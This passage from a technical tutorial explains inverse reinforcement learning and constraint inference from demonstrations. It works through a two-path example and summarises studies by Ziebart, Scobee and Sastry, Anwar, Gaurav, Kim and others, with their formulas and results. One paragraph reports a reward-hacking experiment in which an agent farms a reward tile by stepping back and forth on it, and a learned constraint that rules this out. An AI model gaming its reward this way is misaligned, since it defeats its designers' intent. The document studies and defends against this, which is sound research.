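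Suppose the expert takes the long path on 8 trips out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1, which under the model implies a reward gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in favour of the long path. The known reward favours the short path by 1, so if the learner attributes the whole difference to X, the penalty on X must be $1 + \ln 4 \approx 2.39$. The loop approaches this value step by step. Without a penalty, the model gives the short path a probability of $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$, against the expert's 0.2. The gradient is $0.2 - 0.73 = -0.53$, so with a step size of 1 the penalty becomes 0.53. The short path's probability falls to 0.62, and the next two steps raise the penalty to 0.95 and then 1.26. It keeps rising towards 2.39, where the model's frequencies match the expert's.

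This estimate is possible because the expert went through X on two trips. If all 10 trips had followed the long path, a larger penalty would always have fitted slightly better, and the loop would never have settled. Regularisation stops this growth by discouraging large weights. For example, if it subtracts 1 from the log likelihood for every unit of penalty, 10 trips without a visit to X give a penalty of about 3.2, and 100 such trips give about 5.6. These figures depend partly on the choice of regulariser and the number of recordings, not only on how bad X is.

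Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. For trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the actual one, compared with 75.3% for a margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. All the models received the destination as input. Because the reward was the same for every trip, the learner could combine trips to thousands of destinations and then plan a route to a new one, which is an advantage over a plain clone.

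When actions have uncertain outcomes, the path formula needs an approximation that holds only if chance has a limited effect on behaviour. A later version, *maximum causal entropy*, avoids this by giving the agent a bonus only for randomness in its own choices. The probability of an action at each state is then proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward from that action onwards, including bonuses. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this model is the same as dynamic discrete choice, which economists have used for decades. In the economists' version, the agent always picks the best option, but the value of each option includes a random amount that only the agent can see. The recordings therefore can't show whether an expert who goes through X on 2 of 10 trips had private reasons on those two trips or was just inconsistent.

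### What the behaviour leaves undetermined

An engineer who wants a policy for the same environment can use any of the matching rewards, because they all lead to the same behaviour there. But the choice matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know the expert's aims, or to an engineer who wants to use the reward elsewhere.

The main source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Assign any number $\eta(s)$ to each state and change the reward to

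$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Along any path, what one step subtracts the next step adds back, so the total changes only by $\eta$ of the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so no policy gains on any other. On the two-path map without discounting, setting $\eta(\text{X}) = 2.39$ and $\eta = 0$ elsewhere removes the penalty from X and puts it on the step that leads into X. The expert's behaviour is the same under both rewards.

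The difference matters if someone builds a side street from the long path to X. An agent who takes the side street still incurs a penalty on X but avoids a penalty on the old way in.

Under the maximum-entropy model, shaping is nearly the only ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for continuous as well as finite state spaces, that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping and by changes to states and actions that never occur. This is still a lot of freedom. With 36 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 144 numbers, and shaping can change it in 36 independent ways. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) writes out the whole set of rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ over a finite number of steps:

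$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a|s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

Here $\nu_t$ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task. If $\nu$ is zero throughout, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. At the fork, that reward is $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for the long path and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for the short one. The log probabilities of a perfect clone are therefore already a valid reward. So without further assumptions, IRL in a single environment can't extract anything from the recordings that the clone doesn't contain.

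The extra content has to come from somewhere else. Ziebart and colleagues get it from their 22 road features, which give a mile of motorway the same reward wherever it is. *Efficient Reward Identification* gets it from a preference for rewards with few non-zero entries or a simple matrix structure. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for buying nothing, and Kang derives the classical result that this determines the other rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats such a normalisation as a way to select one reward from a set that the data can't distinguish. If the assumed value is wrong, the selected reward will still reproduce the observed behaviour but may predict the wrong behaviour once the dynamics change.

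The scale of the reward is also uncertain. If the expert always acts optimally, doubling the reward doesn't change its behavior. The maximum-entropy model fixes the scale only by assuming how consistent the expert is. If path probabilities are proportional to $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, the penalty on X that explains 8 trips in 10 is $1 + \beta\ln 4$. This is 1.69 for $\beta = 0.5$, 2.39 for $\beta = 1$ and 3.77 for $\beta = 2$. The frequencies don't determine $\beta$, so a penalty of 2.39 is only as reliable as the assumed model of the expert.

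In games, recovering the exact reward can be even harder. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that it can be impossible from a single fixed pair of policies, and instead recovers a reward under which a player would respond to its opponent roughly as it does under the true reward.

### Watching the expert in more than one environment

More demonstrations in the same environment improve the estimate of the expert's policy, but they don't reduce the ambiguity from shaping, and neither do more experts with the same reward and the same dynamics. Demonstrations under different dynamics do reduce it, because the shaping formula depends on where each action leads. A reward that fits the expert in two environments must belong to both sets of candidates, and if the environments differ enough, the sets share little besides the true reward and constant shifts of it. On the map with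 the side street, an expert who avoids X from both directions gives evidence for a penalty on X itself.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments a learner should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain but the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily vary the weight or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their learner first cycles through all the available dynamics until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the dynamics under which demonstrations would reveal the most about the parts of the reward where its estimate is most uncertain. Dynamics are informative about a part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour under them. If the behaviour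 would stay the same, more demonstrations under those dynamics won't improve the estimate of that part.

After the first phase, the learner's worst loss on any of the available dynamics provably shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds, regardless of how many dynamics there are. For dynamics outside this set, an error may remain that more data can't remove. In experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how consistent the expert is.

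*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the transition matrices across environments are linearly independent, transfer is guaranteed even when the reward isn't fully identified. How much the learner has to know about the reward depends on how different the new environment may be.

### Known constraints and an unknown reward

Sometimes the learner knows the limits the expert obeys, such as a speed limit, but not the expert's reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) analyses this case. It is the reverse of constraint inference, where the learner knows the reward and infers the constraints.

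Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's smallest example has one state and two actions. The second action's reward is 2 higher than the first's, so an unconstrained maximum-entropy expert would choose it 88% of the time, but a constraint limits it to 75%. A learner that ignores the constraint infers from the 3-to-1 odds that the reward gap is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ instead of 2. A learner that accounts for the constraint can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10. They prove that, in general, whenever the expert is right at the limit of a constraint, the recordings no longer determine the reward even up to shaping, because a stronger preference for crossing the limit would produce the same behaviour.

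This gives a second explanation for the expert who goes through X on 2 trips out of 10: X may not be unpleasant at all, but a rule may allow it on at most one trip in five. With the original rewards of 10 and 9, the expert would take the short path 73% of the time without the rule, which limits it to 20%. The Lagrange multiplier for this rule is 2.39, the same value that unconstrained IRL finds as a penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with entropy in the objective, solving the constrained problem is equivalent to maximising the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. The optimal policy is unique, so the tie that complicated the earlier fair coin toss doesn't arise.

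But the penalty depends on both the expert's reward and the limit, so it goes out of date when either changes. If the rule changes to allow X on half of all trips, the multiplier falls to 1 and the expert uses the whole allowance. An agent trained on the old penalty of 2.39 would still go through X on only a fifth of its trips.

Under the main theorem on transfer, which covers entropy and similar regularisers, an inferred reward is guaranteed to give the right behaviour under all nearby dynamics and all constraint thresholds only if it equals the expert's reward up to a constant. Demonstrations from one environment can't identify the reward this precisely if it may be any function of state and action. They can if the learner restricts the reward to a weighted sum of features and no combination of those features can reproduce a shaping term or the cost of a constraint. Anyone who knows the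 dynamics and the constraints can check this condition on the features by computing the rank of a matrix.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. They gave the learner the expert's exact occupancy measure, so none of the errors came from limited data. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. The losses below are measured in return per step, including the entropy bonus.

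| Learner | Reward features | Loss with the same limits | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | 20 boundary cells | below $10^{-13}$ | below $10^{-13}$ |
| Knows the constraints | All 36 cells | below $10^{-9}$ | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints | 20 boundary cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints | All 36 cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Only the 20 boundary features satisfy the rank condition. With the larger set of features, the learner that ignores the constraints fits the expert's behaviour better in training, but its reward transfers worse, presumably because the learner can represent the restricted areas as cells with a low reward. When the learner knows the constraints, using features that fail the rank condition does very little harm on this grid, but the theorem does not guarantee that this will hold elsewhere.

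On the two-path map, the rank condition fails if the reward can include a term for X. Suppose the learner knows that the rule allows X on one trip in five. The expert may also dislike X, and the recordings show only that the dislike and the multiplier add up to 2.39. The dislike could account for all of this total, in which case the rule has no effect, or for none of it. Recordings made under a looser rule would separate the dislike from the multiplier. If the expert still went through X on only a fifth of its trips, the original rule had not been limiting its use of X.

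## Constraint inference: recovering what the expert will not do

Constraint inference separates a rule from a dislike by assuming that the learner already knows the expert's reward, including any dislikes. If the learner finds a behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the expert never chose, something about that behaviour is probably forbidden. The expert's long trips on the two-path map therefore suggest that something on the short path is forbidden.

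If the expert never makes mistakes, constraints can be inferred by deduction, as Chou and colleagues do. They sample trajectories that do better than the demonstration. Each of these must break the unknown constraint in some state the expert never visited, since every state the expert visited is safe. Many sets of forbidden states usually meet this requirement, and Chou and colleagues left open how to choose among them. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) rank the sets by how probable they make the demonstrations.

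### The likelihood of a set of constraints

Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as a set $C$ of state-action pairs that the expert's trips never include. It can rule out a state, an action, or a feature that several states share. Their example is a general-purpose car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may stay below 100 km/h because that is the speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because its engine can't accelerate faster. Both limits count as constraints, and the recordings don't show which is legal and which is physical. The difference matters for a more powerful car on the same road, because the speed limit still applies but the old engine's limit doesn't.

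The likelihood comes from the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trip $\xi$ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward $R(\xi)$. A constraint removes the trips that break it and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if } \xi \text{ respects } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ respects } C} e^{R(\xi')}$$

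For $N$ independent demonstrations that all respect $C$, the likelihood is

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

If any demonstration breaks $C$, the likelihood is zero. The product on the right doesn't depend on $C$, so the best constraint is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$ among those that no demonstration breaks. This constraint rules out as much of an unconstrained expert's likely behavior as possible without ruling out anything the expert did.

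On the two-path map with no constraint, the long path has probability $e^9/(e^9+e^{10}) \approx 0.269$, so ten long trips have a likelihood of about 2 in a million. If X is forbidden, the long path is the only one available and the likelihood is 1. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally probable beforehand. Under that assumption, if the only candidates are a ban on X and no constraint, the probability of the ban is 79% after one long trip and 98% after three.

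These figures depend on how strongly the expert pursues reward. If the expert cares a tenth as much, the gap of 1 between the paths counts as only 0.1, and with no constraint, the likelihood of ten long trips is about 6 in 10,000. This is still strong evidence for the ban, but about 300 times weaker.

A single trip through X reduces the likelihood of a ban on X to zero. If an expert goes through X on 2 trips out of 10, this method therefore rules out a constraint on X, although maximum-entropy IRL could fit a penalty of 2.39 to the same data. If the expert takes the long route on all 10 trips, the data are ideal for inferring a hard constraint, but IRL gives no finite penalty without a regulariser. Scobee and Sastry regard the method's intolerance of violations as a drawback, because people often record trips without labelling the ones that went wrong.

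### Adding one constraint at a time

If $C$ can be any set, the likelihood is highest when $C$ contains everything the expert didn't do, which would stop an agent from doing anything new. One remedy is to choose from a library of plausible constraints. Another is to penalise large sets, but the number of sets to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. Scobee and Sastry instead start with an empty set and add one state, action or feature at a time.

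In each round, the algorithm first computes how a maximum-entropy expert would behave under the constraints found so far. It then computes the share of that expert's trips on which each state, action or feature would occur at least once. The visit counts used in maximum-entropy IRL would be misleading here, because banning a cell that one trip crosses five times removes only one trip. The algorithm forbids the candidate with the largest share among those that appear in no demonstration. If this leaves a state with no permitted action, the algorithm also forbids any action that is certain to lead there, and it repeats this step backwards until it finds no more dead ends.

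The algorithm stops when another constraint would hardly bring the predicted trips closer to the demonstrated ones. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a new constraint removes a share $q$ of the trips the current model predicts, this divergence falls by exactly $-\ln(1-q)$. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1, so a constraint must remove at least 9.5% of the predicted trips to be added. On the two-path map, forbidding X removes 73% of the predicted trips and lowers the divergence by 1.31, to zero. Forbidding the state just before or just after X would do equally well.

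Choosing the best single constraint in each round doesn't always produce the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least a fraction $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability mass that the best $i$ constraints would remove. This lower bound is 75% for two constraints and never falls below about 63%.

They tested the algorithm in a grid world of 81 cells, where an agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right by a short route. From 100 demonstrations, it recovered true constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move. False constraints were more common with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. If the expert crosses a permitted cell on 15% of trips, for example, there is about a 20% chance that none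 of ten demonstrations will include it, and the algorithm may then forbid it. With 100 demonstrations, at least one will almost certainly include the cell.

A second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, which Scobee and Sastry divided into cells one foot square. They had no reward function for walking, so they first inferred one by applying maximum-entropy IRL to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the room, but also wrongly forbade three cells outside it. It didn't forbid every cell of the obstacle, because forbidding some of them already made people unlikely to cross the others. A lower threshold would have included more of the obstacle's cells but risked adding more false constraints.

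The likelihood formula is exact only if actions have deterministic outcomes. Liu and colleagues describe a later version for uncertain outcomes. It permits an action if the chance of that action leading into a forbidden state is below a limit, and it estimates both the limit and the forbidden states.

### A neural network for the constraint

The greedy algorithm needs a list of all states and a model of the dynamics. Neither is practical for a simulated robot whose state is 113 continuous numbers. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which outputs a number near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. The value for a whole trip, $\zeta(\xi)$, is the product of the values for its steps, so one forbidden step brings it close to zero.

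This product takes the place of the yes-or-no condition in the likelihood. The gradient of the average log likelihood with respect to the network's parameters is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla \log \zeta(\xi_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\xi)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the maximum-entropy policy under the current constraint. Training raises $\zeta$ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's, and the two effects cancel where both behave alike. The method therefore alternates between two tasks. Constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns as much of the known reward as it can while obeying the current classifier. The classifier then learns to reject whatever this policy does that the expert doesn't.

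On the two-path map, the first policy mostly takes the short path, so training lowers $\zeta$ at every state that lies only on that path. Once the policy switches to the long path, it matches the expert, and training no longer changes the classifier.

A neural network can overfit just as a list can, by rejecting everything the expert didn't do. Anwar and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to $|1-\zeta(\xi)|$ for each of the expert's and the learner's trips, which pushes the classifier to permit more. They intend this to favour the smallest constraint that explains the expert. But the penalty as they write it applies to whole trips, and $\zeta(\xi)$ is near zero for a trip through X whether the classifier rejects only X or also the states on either side. So the penalty does little to help the classifier locate the violation within a bad trip.

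Training a new policy after every change to the classifier would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse trips from an older policy and weight each step by the ratio of the new $\zeta$ to the old one. Once the classifier has changed so much that the old trips are no longer representative, they stop updating it and train a new policy. In tests on a simulated running robot, both the weighting and the early stopping were important.

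One of their experiments concerns *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. An agent on a rectangular track gets a reward of 3 each time it drives onto a golden tile. The designer wants it to drive laps, but it can earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. The method learns to rule this out from demonstrations of an expert who drives laps and earns less. In two other experiments, a simulated four-legged robot ("Ant") and a two-legged one ("HalfCheetah") earn reward for covering distance. Both can run backwards more easily than forwards, but the experts never go more than three units behind the origin. The learned policies eventually performed as well as the experts on all three tasks.

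Anwar and colleagues also tested a variant of GAIL that used the known reward, with the logarithm of the discriminator's output added as a correction. It did equally well on these tasks. The methods differed only when the learned constraints were reused on two other robots, the four-legged robot with two legs disabled and a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for driving in a circle. Agents trained under the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method performed as well as an expert on both robots. Agents trained under the GAIL variant's constraint never broke the true constraint, but they earned less reward than an agent trained without any constraint, even though a violation ended the episode. The GAIL variant's constraint evidently ruled out far too much, which had not shown in the results on the original task.

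The transfer to the point-shaped robot required the designers to know that the constraint concerned position. The two robots have only their position in common, so Anwar and colleagues retrained the classifier with position as its only input. The retrained classifier therefore can't classify a leg movement as forbidden.

### Limits on an average

The methods so far infer hard constraints. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers soft ones, such as a limit of three units of energy per trip on average. Soft constraints allow for noisy sensors and occasional violations in the recordings.

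The method keeps a growing collection $\Pi$ of policies and alternates between two steps. The first finds the policy with the highest known reward whose cost is within the threshold $\epsilon$, and adds it to the collection. The second changes the cost function so that the whole collection becomes as expensive as possible while the expert stays within the threshold:

$$c \;\leftarrow\; \arg\max_{c}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi,c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_E,c)\leq\epsilon$$

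Gaurav and colleagues prove that this process ends with a policy equivalent to the expert's if rewards are never negative, there are finitely many policies, and no other policy earns exactly what the expert earns. The expert's policy is always within the threshold, so any other policy that the first step finds must earn more than the expert. If the cost is the reward, scaled so that the expert's total is exactly $\epsilon$, every policy that earns more than the expert has a cost above $\epsilon$. The second step can therefore always rule out the whole collection until the collection includes the expert's policy.

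The cost function in this proof shows that the theorem guarantees little about the constraint. On the two-path map, it gives the long path a cost of $\epsilon$ and the short path a cost of $1.11\epsilon$, which is equivalent to forbidding any reward above 9. This rule fits the recordings perfectly, but it does not involve X and would restrict an agent on any task where the reward can exceed 9.

The theorem does not apply to the version that Gaurav and colleagues run. That version maximises the cost of a weighted mixture of the collected policies, which is easier to compute than the minimum over all of them. The weights favour policies and trips unlike the expert's, since raising the cost of expert-like trips would conflict with the requirement that the expert stay within the threshold. They enforce that requirement with a fixed penalty because a Lagrange multiplier made training oscillate.

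The learned constraint was evaluated by its mean squared error against the true constraint, which is 1 in forbidden places and 0 elsewhere. A network that always outputs 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

| Task | GAIL variant | Hard-constraint classifier | Soft-constraint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid world B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Balancing a pole, on the right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
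| Balancing a pole, in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Two-legged robot | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The hard-constraint classifier of Anwar and colleagues does worse than a constant 0.5 on three of the six tasks, including both robots from its original tests, though the limit here is tighter. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it may need more careful tuning for each task. On the two-legged robot, it recovered a worse constraint than the soft-constraint method, but its policy resembled the expert's more closely on average, with large differences between runs.

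Some randomness in the environment can help. In grid world A, Gaurav and colleagues made the agent slip in a random direction on 10% of its moves, and the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 because the trips covered more of the grid. At 50%, the demonstrations were so noisy that the error returned to 0.08.

#### Following distances on a motorway

Gaurav and colleagues also applied the method to human drivers, using about 100 trips from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. The agent controls a car's acceleration and must reach the end of a stretch of road without colliding. The constraint network receives the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, measured between their centres.

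All three methods found that drivers keep a larger distance at higher speeds. At 72 km/h the required distance was 60 to 80 metres. At 144 km/h it was 125 to 150 metres for the soft-constraint method and 160 to 180 metres for the other two. Those two also forbade more of the situations that the recorded drivers had been in. Because nobody knows the true constraint, this is the main evidence that the soft-constraint method did better.

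At either speed, the distance takes between three and four seconds to drive, longer than the two-second gap that driving schools commonly teach. The drivers may have had plenty of room. If so, the learned boundary shows how close they usually came to the car in front, not how close they were willing to come.

The constraint learned in a second motorway experiment is harder to interpret as a safety rule. From about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicles nearby, the method learned that a car 10 metres to one side of its target lane must move towards it at 1 m/s or more, while a car 2.5 metres away may move in either direction. The two competing methods did not find a sensible constraint. On an empty road, moving away from the target lane is pointless for a driver who wants to change lanes, but it isn't dangerous. The network may have learned part of the drivers' goal and represented it as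 a constraint.

### Three nested problems

Liu and colleagues, following Kim and colleagues, write the whole task as one optimisation with three levels. For a hard constraint, and without the entropy terms, it is

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\geq 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c)\;-\;J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\Big]$$

The innermost level is ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the best policy when each unit of cost carries a penalty of $\lambda$. The middle level raises $\lambda$ if that policy incurs more cost than the expert. The outermost level shifts the cost towards things the policy does and the expert doesn't. Because the policy could always copy the expert, the bracket can never end up above zero. It reaches zero when no policy beats the expert at the current $\lambda$.

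On the two-path map, a cost of zero everywhere leaves the bracket at $9-10=-1$, whatever the price. A cost of 1 on the long path lowers the bracket as the price rises, so the middle level keeps the price at zero and the bracket stays at $-1$. With a cost of 1 on X, the best policy earns the larger of $10-\lambda$ on the short path and 9 on the long one. Once the price reaches 1, the bracket is zero and the constraint explains the expert's choice of the long path.

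The practical methods handle the levels differently. Scobee and Sastry don't need a multiplier, because deleting an action has the same effect as giving it an infinite penalty. Anwar and colleagues adjust the multiplier and the policy together, then update the classifier. Gaurav and colleagues' own solver replaces the middle level with a correction that brings the policy's cost back within the threshold before each step towards more reward. Since $\lambda$ and $c$ appear in the formula only as a product, one could also try to learn the product directly and drop a level.

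### Which costs can explain the expert

Yue and colleagues characterise all the minimal cost functions that make the expert's policy optimal, rather than searching for just one. Their conditions compare each action with what the expert would do in the same state. The *reward advantage* of an action is the extra return from taking it once and then following the expert's policy. Let $Q^c(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert's policy, and $V^c(s)$ the expected total cost of following that policy from state $s$.

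| Action in state $s$ | Reward advantage | Condition on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | Any | $Q^c(s,a) = V^c(s)$ |
| The expert never takes it | Positive | $Q^c(s,a) > V^c(s)$ |
| The expert never takes it | Zero or negative | $Q^c(s,a) \leq V^c(s)$ |

The middle row gives this section's central inference exactly. If an action would earn more and the expert never takes it, it must cost more than what the expert does. For a hard constraint, the expert's own cost is zero, so the action need only have a positive cost. For a soft constraint, such an action also implies that the expert has used its whole allowance, because otherwise it could have taken the action occasionally and earned more. The conditions for soft constraints hold only if the expert's policy is deterministic. When an expert chooses at random between a low-cost and a high-cost action, its behaviour reveals only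 their average cost.

The last row keeps the constraint minimal. Driving into a ditch loses reward, so avoiding ditches is no evidence of a rule against them, and the inferred cost of entering one needn't exceed the cost of staying on the road. The grid-world agent that never moved up and to the left is a similar case.

These conditions also show how to locate the prohibition on the short path, which recordings of the long path can't do. Suppose the learner could put the expert on the short path, just before X, and the expert turned round. Entering the short path would then have no reward advantage, because the expert would only come back. Continuing towards the goal from just before X would have a reward advantage, so the prohibition belongs on the step into X. To learn this, the learner has to observe the expert in places where the expert doesn't normally go.

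### Exploring to find the constraint

Earlier methods mostly assumed that the learner knows the dynamics or can ask a simulator about any state and action. In Yue and colleagues' setting, the learner has to travel to a state to observe what the expert would do there and what its own action leads to. This demands a lot of the expert and is similar to what DAgger requires.

Yue and colleagues show that the error in the inferred cost of an action comes from errors in the estimated dynamics and the estimated reward advantage, which itself depends on both the dynamics and the expert's policy. They derive an upper limit on the combined error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action. Their first algorithm, BEAR, uses this limit as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a policy that leads the learner to the places where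 the constraint is most uncertain.

The number of samples that BEAR needs is at most proportional to the number of state-action pairs and to the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes up to four times as many samples. The bound also rises as reward differences shrink. If the smallest nonzero advantage, positive or negative, is a tenth as large, the bound is about a hundred times higher, so a prohibition that reduces the expert's reward only slightly can take many samples to find.

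BEAR explores uncertain places even if no sensible policy would visit them. The second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that might still turn out to be optimal, those with a high estimated reward and an estimated cost not far above the limit. Yue and colleagues compared both algorithms with four standard ways of exploring, such as acting at random, in their four grid worlds, where 5% of moves went astray. All six performed about equally well in the end, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. It also found usable constraints in a maze with continuous positions, which the theory doesn't cover.

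PCSE looks for constraints in high-reward areas, because a constraint there could explain why the expert avoids them. The learner is also most likely to violate a constraint in these areas before inferring it. On a real road, the learner would have to take the short path to find out what is wrong with it, so this kind of exploration should be done in a simulator or somewhere else a violation does no harm.

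## What a recovered constraint does and does not describe

People infer a constraint to use it on tasks the expert never performed, where it can fail in two opposite ways. An over-cautious constraint forbids everything the expert didn't do, so an agent that obeys it can only go where the expert went. A minimal constraint forbids just enough to explain the expert's choices, so it omits every prohibition the expert could obey without losing reward.

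Suppose the two-path map also contains a dangerous quarry, and a route through it would earn only 5. The expert takes the long path on every trip. An over-cautious learner forbids the quarry and the whole short path, so an agent with a parcel for a house just before X can't deliver it. A minimal learner forbids one state on the short path and permits the quarry, so an agent with an errand on the far side would drive through it.

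The recordings contain almost no evidence about whether the quarry is forbidden. With X closed, a maximum-entropy expert who was free to use the quarry would do so on only 1.8% of trips, so there is about an 83% chance that all ten trips would avoid it. Scobee and Sastry add a constraint only if it removes at least 9.5% of predicted trips, and a ban on the quarry would remove far fewer.

Many learners infer over-cautious constraints because of the way they train. Kim and colleagues point out that a policy trained with an entropy bonus has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates this policy from the expert therefore forbids every state the expert didn't visit.

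### The part of an obstacle that demonstrations can reveal

Even ideal demonstrations leave most of a large forbidden region unproven. Chou and colleagues count a state as guaranteed unsafe only if the demonstrations rule out every explanation in which it is safe. They prove that if the system moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ per time step, all such states lie within $\Delta x$ of the region's edge. A better trajectory through the middle of the region first has to pass through a state near the edge, and a ban on that state alone would explain why the expert didn't take that trajectory. For a round obstacle with a radius of 5 metres and a car that moves at most 1 metre per step, the learner can prove at most that the outer ring, 36% of the area, is unsafe. In continuous time, it can prove this only for the boundary.

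If the learner proves that the whole ring is forbidden, the unproven centre is no danger to the car that gave the demonstrations, because that car can't reach the centre without landing on the ring. But a vehicle that covers 2 metres per step could jump over the ring into the centre.

If the learner knows that the obstacle is a rectangle, for example, proving the outer ring unsafe also proves the inside unsafe. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) shows that the learner can prove only what the assumed shape implies from the outer ring. According to *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), however, the learner can prove that any safe state is safe, because some optimal demonstration passes through it. More varied demonstrations can therefore always reduce over-caution.

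### Many tasks under one constraint

Kim and colleagues get this variety from demonstrations of several tasks that have different known rewards but share the same dynamics and constraint. On the two-path map, two more errands are enough to locate the prohibition on the short path. A delivery to the house just before X shows that the state before X is safe, and a trip to the goal from a house just after X shows that the state after X is safe. X is then the only state on the short path that the expert never enters.

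The multi-task algorithm works like the single-task version, but in each round it trains one policy per task and then uses the pooled data to pick the next constraint. It considers only constraints that the expert satisfies on every task.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task, a policy trained under the best of the learned constraints earns at least as much reward as the expert and, with enough rounds, violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. This guarantee holds even if the expert isn't optimal, but it covers only the demonstrated task, and an over-cautious constraint can satisfy it.

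Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition for recovering the true constraint exactly. It requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, or 144 for a grid of 36 cells and 4 actions. Each policy must come from a task where the constraint lowers the reward the expert can obtain, and no policy's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others'. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal, since an agent usually has reason to visit only some of the states.

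They aim instead for good behaviour on new tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the training tasks. Let $c^*$ be the true constraint, $\tau$ a random task of $T$ steps, and $\pi_\tau$ the policy trained for it under the learned constraint. With high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi_\tau, c^*) - J(\pi_E^\tau, c^*)\big] \leq (e_{\text{opt}} + 3e_{\text{est}})\,T, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi_\tau, r_\tau) - J(\pi_E^\tau, r_\tau)\big] \geq -2e_{\text{est}}\,T$$

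More rounds of training reduce the first error, $e_{\text{opt}}$, and more tasks reduce the second, $e_{\text{est}}$. Halving $e_{\text{est}}$ takes four times as many tasks, but the number of tasks needed to reach a given $e_{\text{est}}$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

These are averages over tasks, so they provide little information about rare dangers. If one task in 1,000 leads past the quarry, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 training tasks does. The average violation stays small because new tasks rarely lead there either. The guarantee no longer applies if the agent then gets a job that takes it past the quarry every day.

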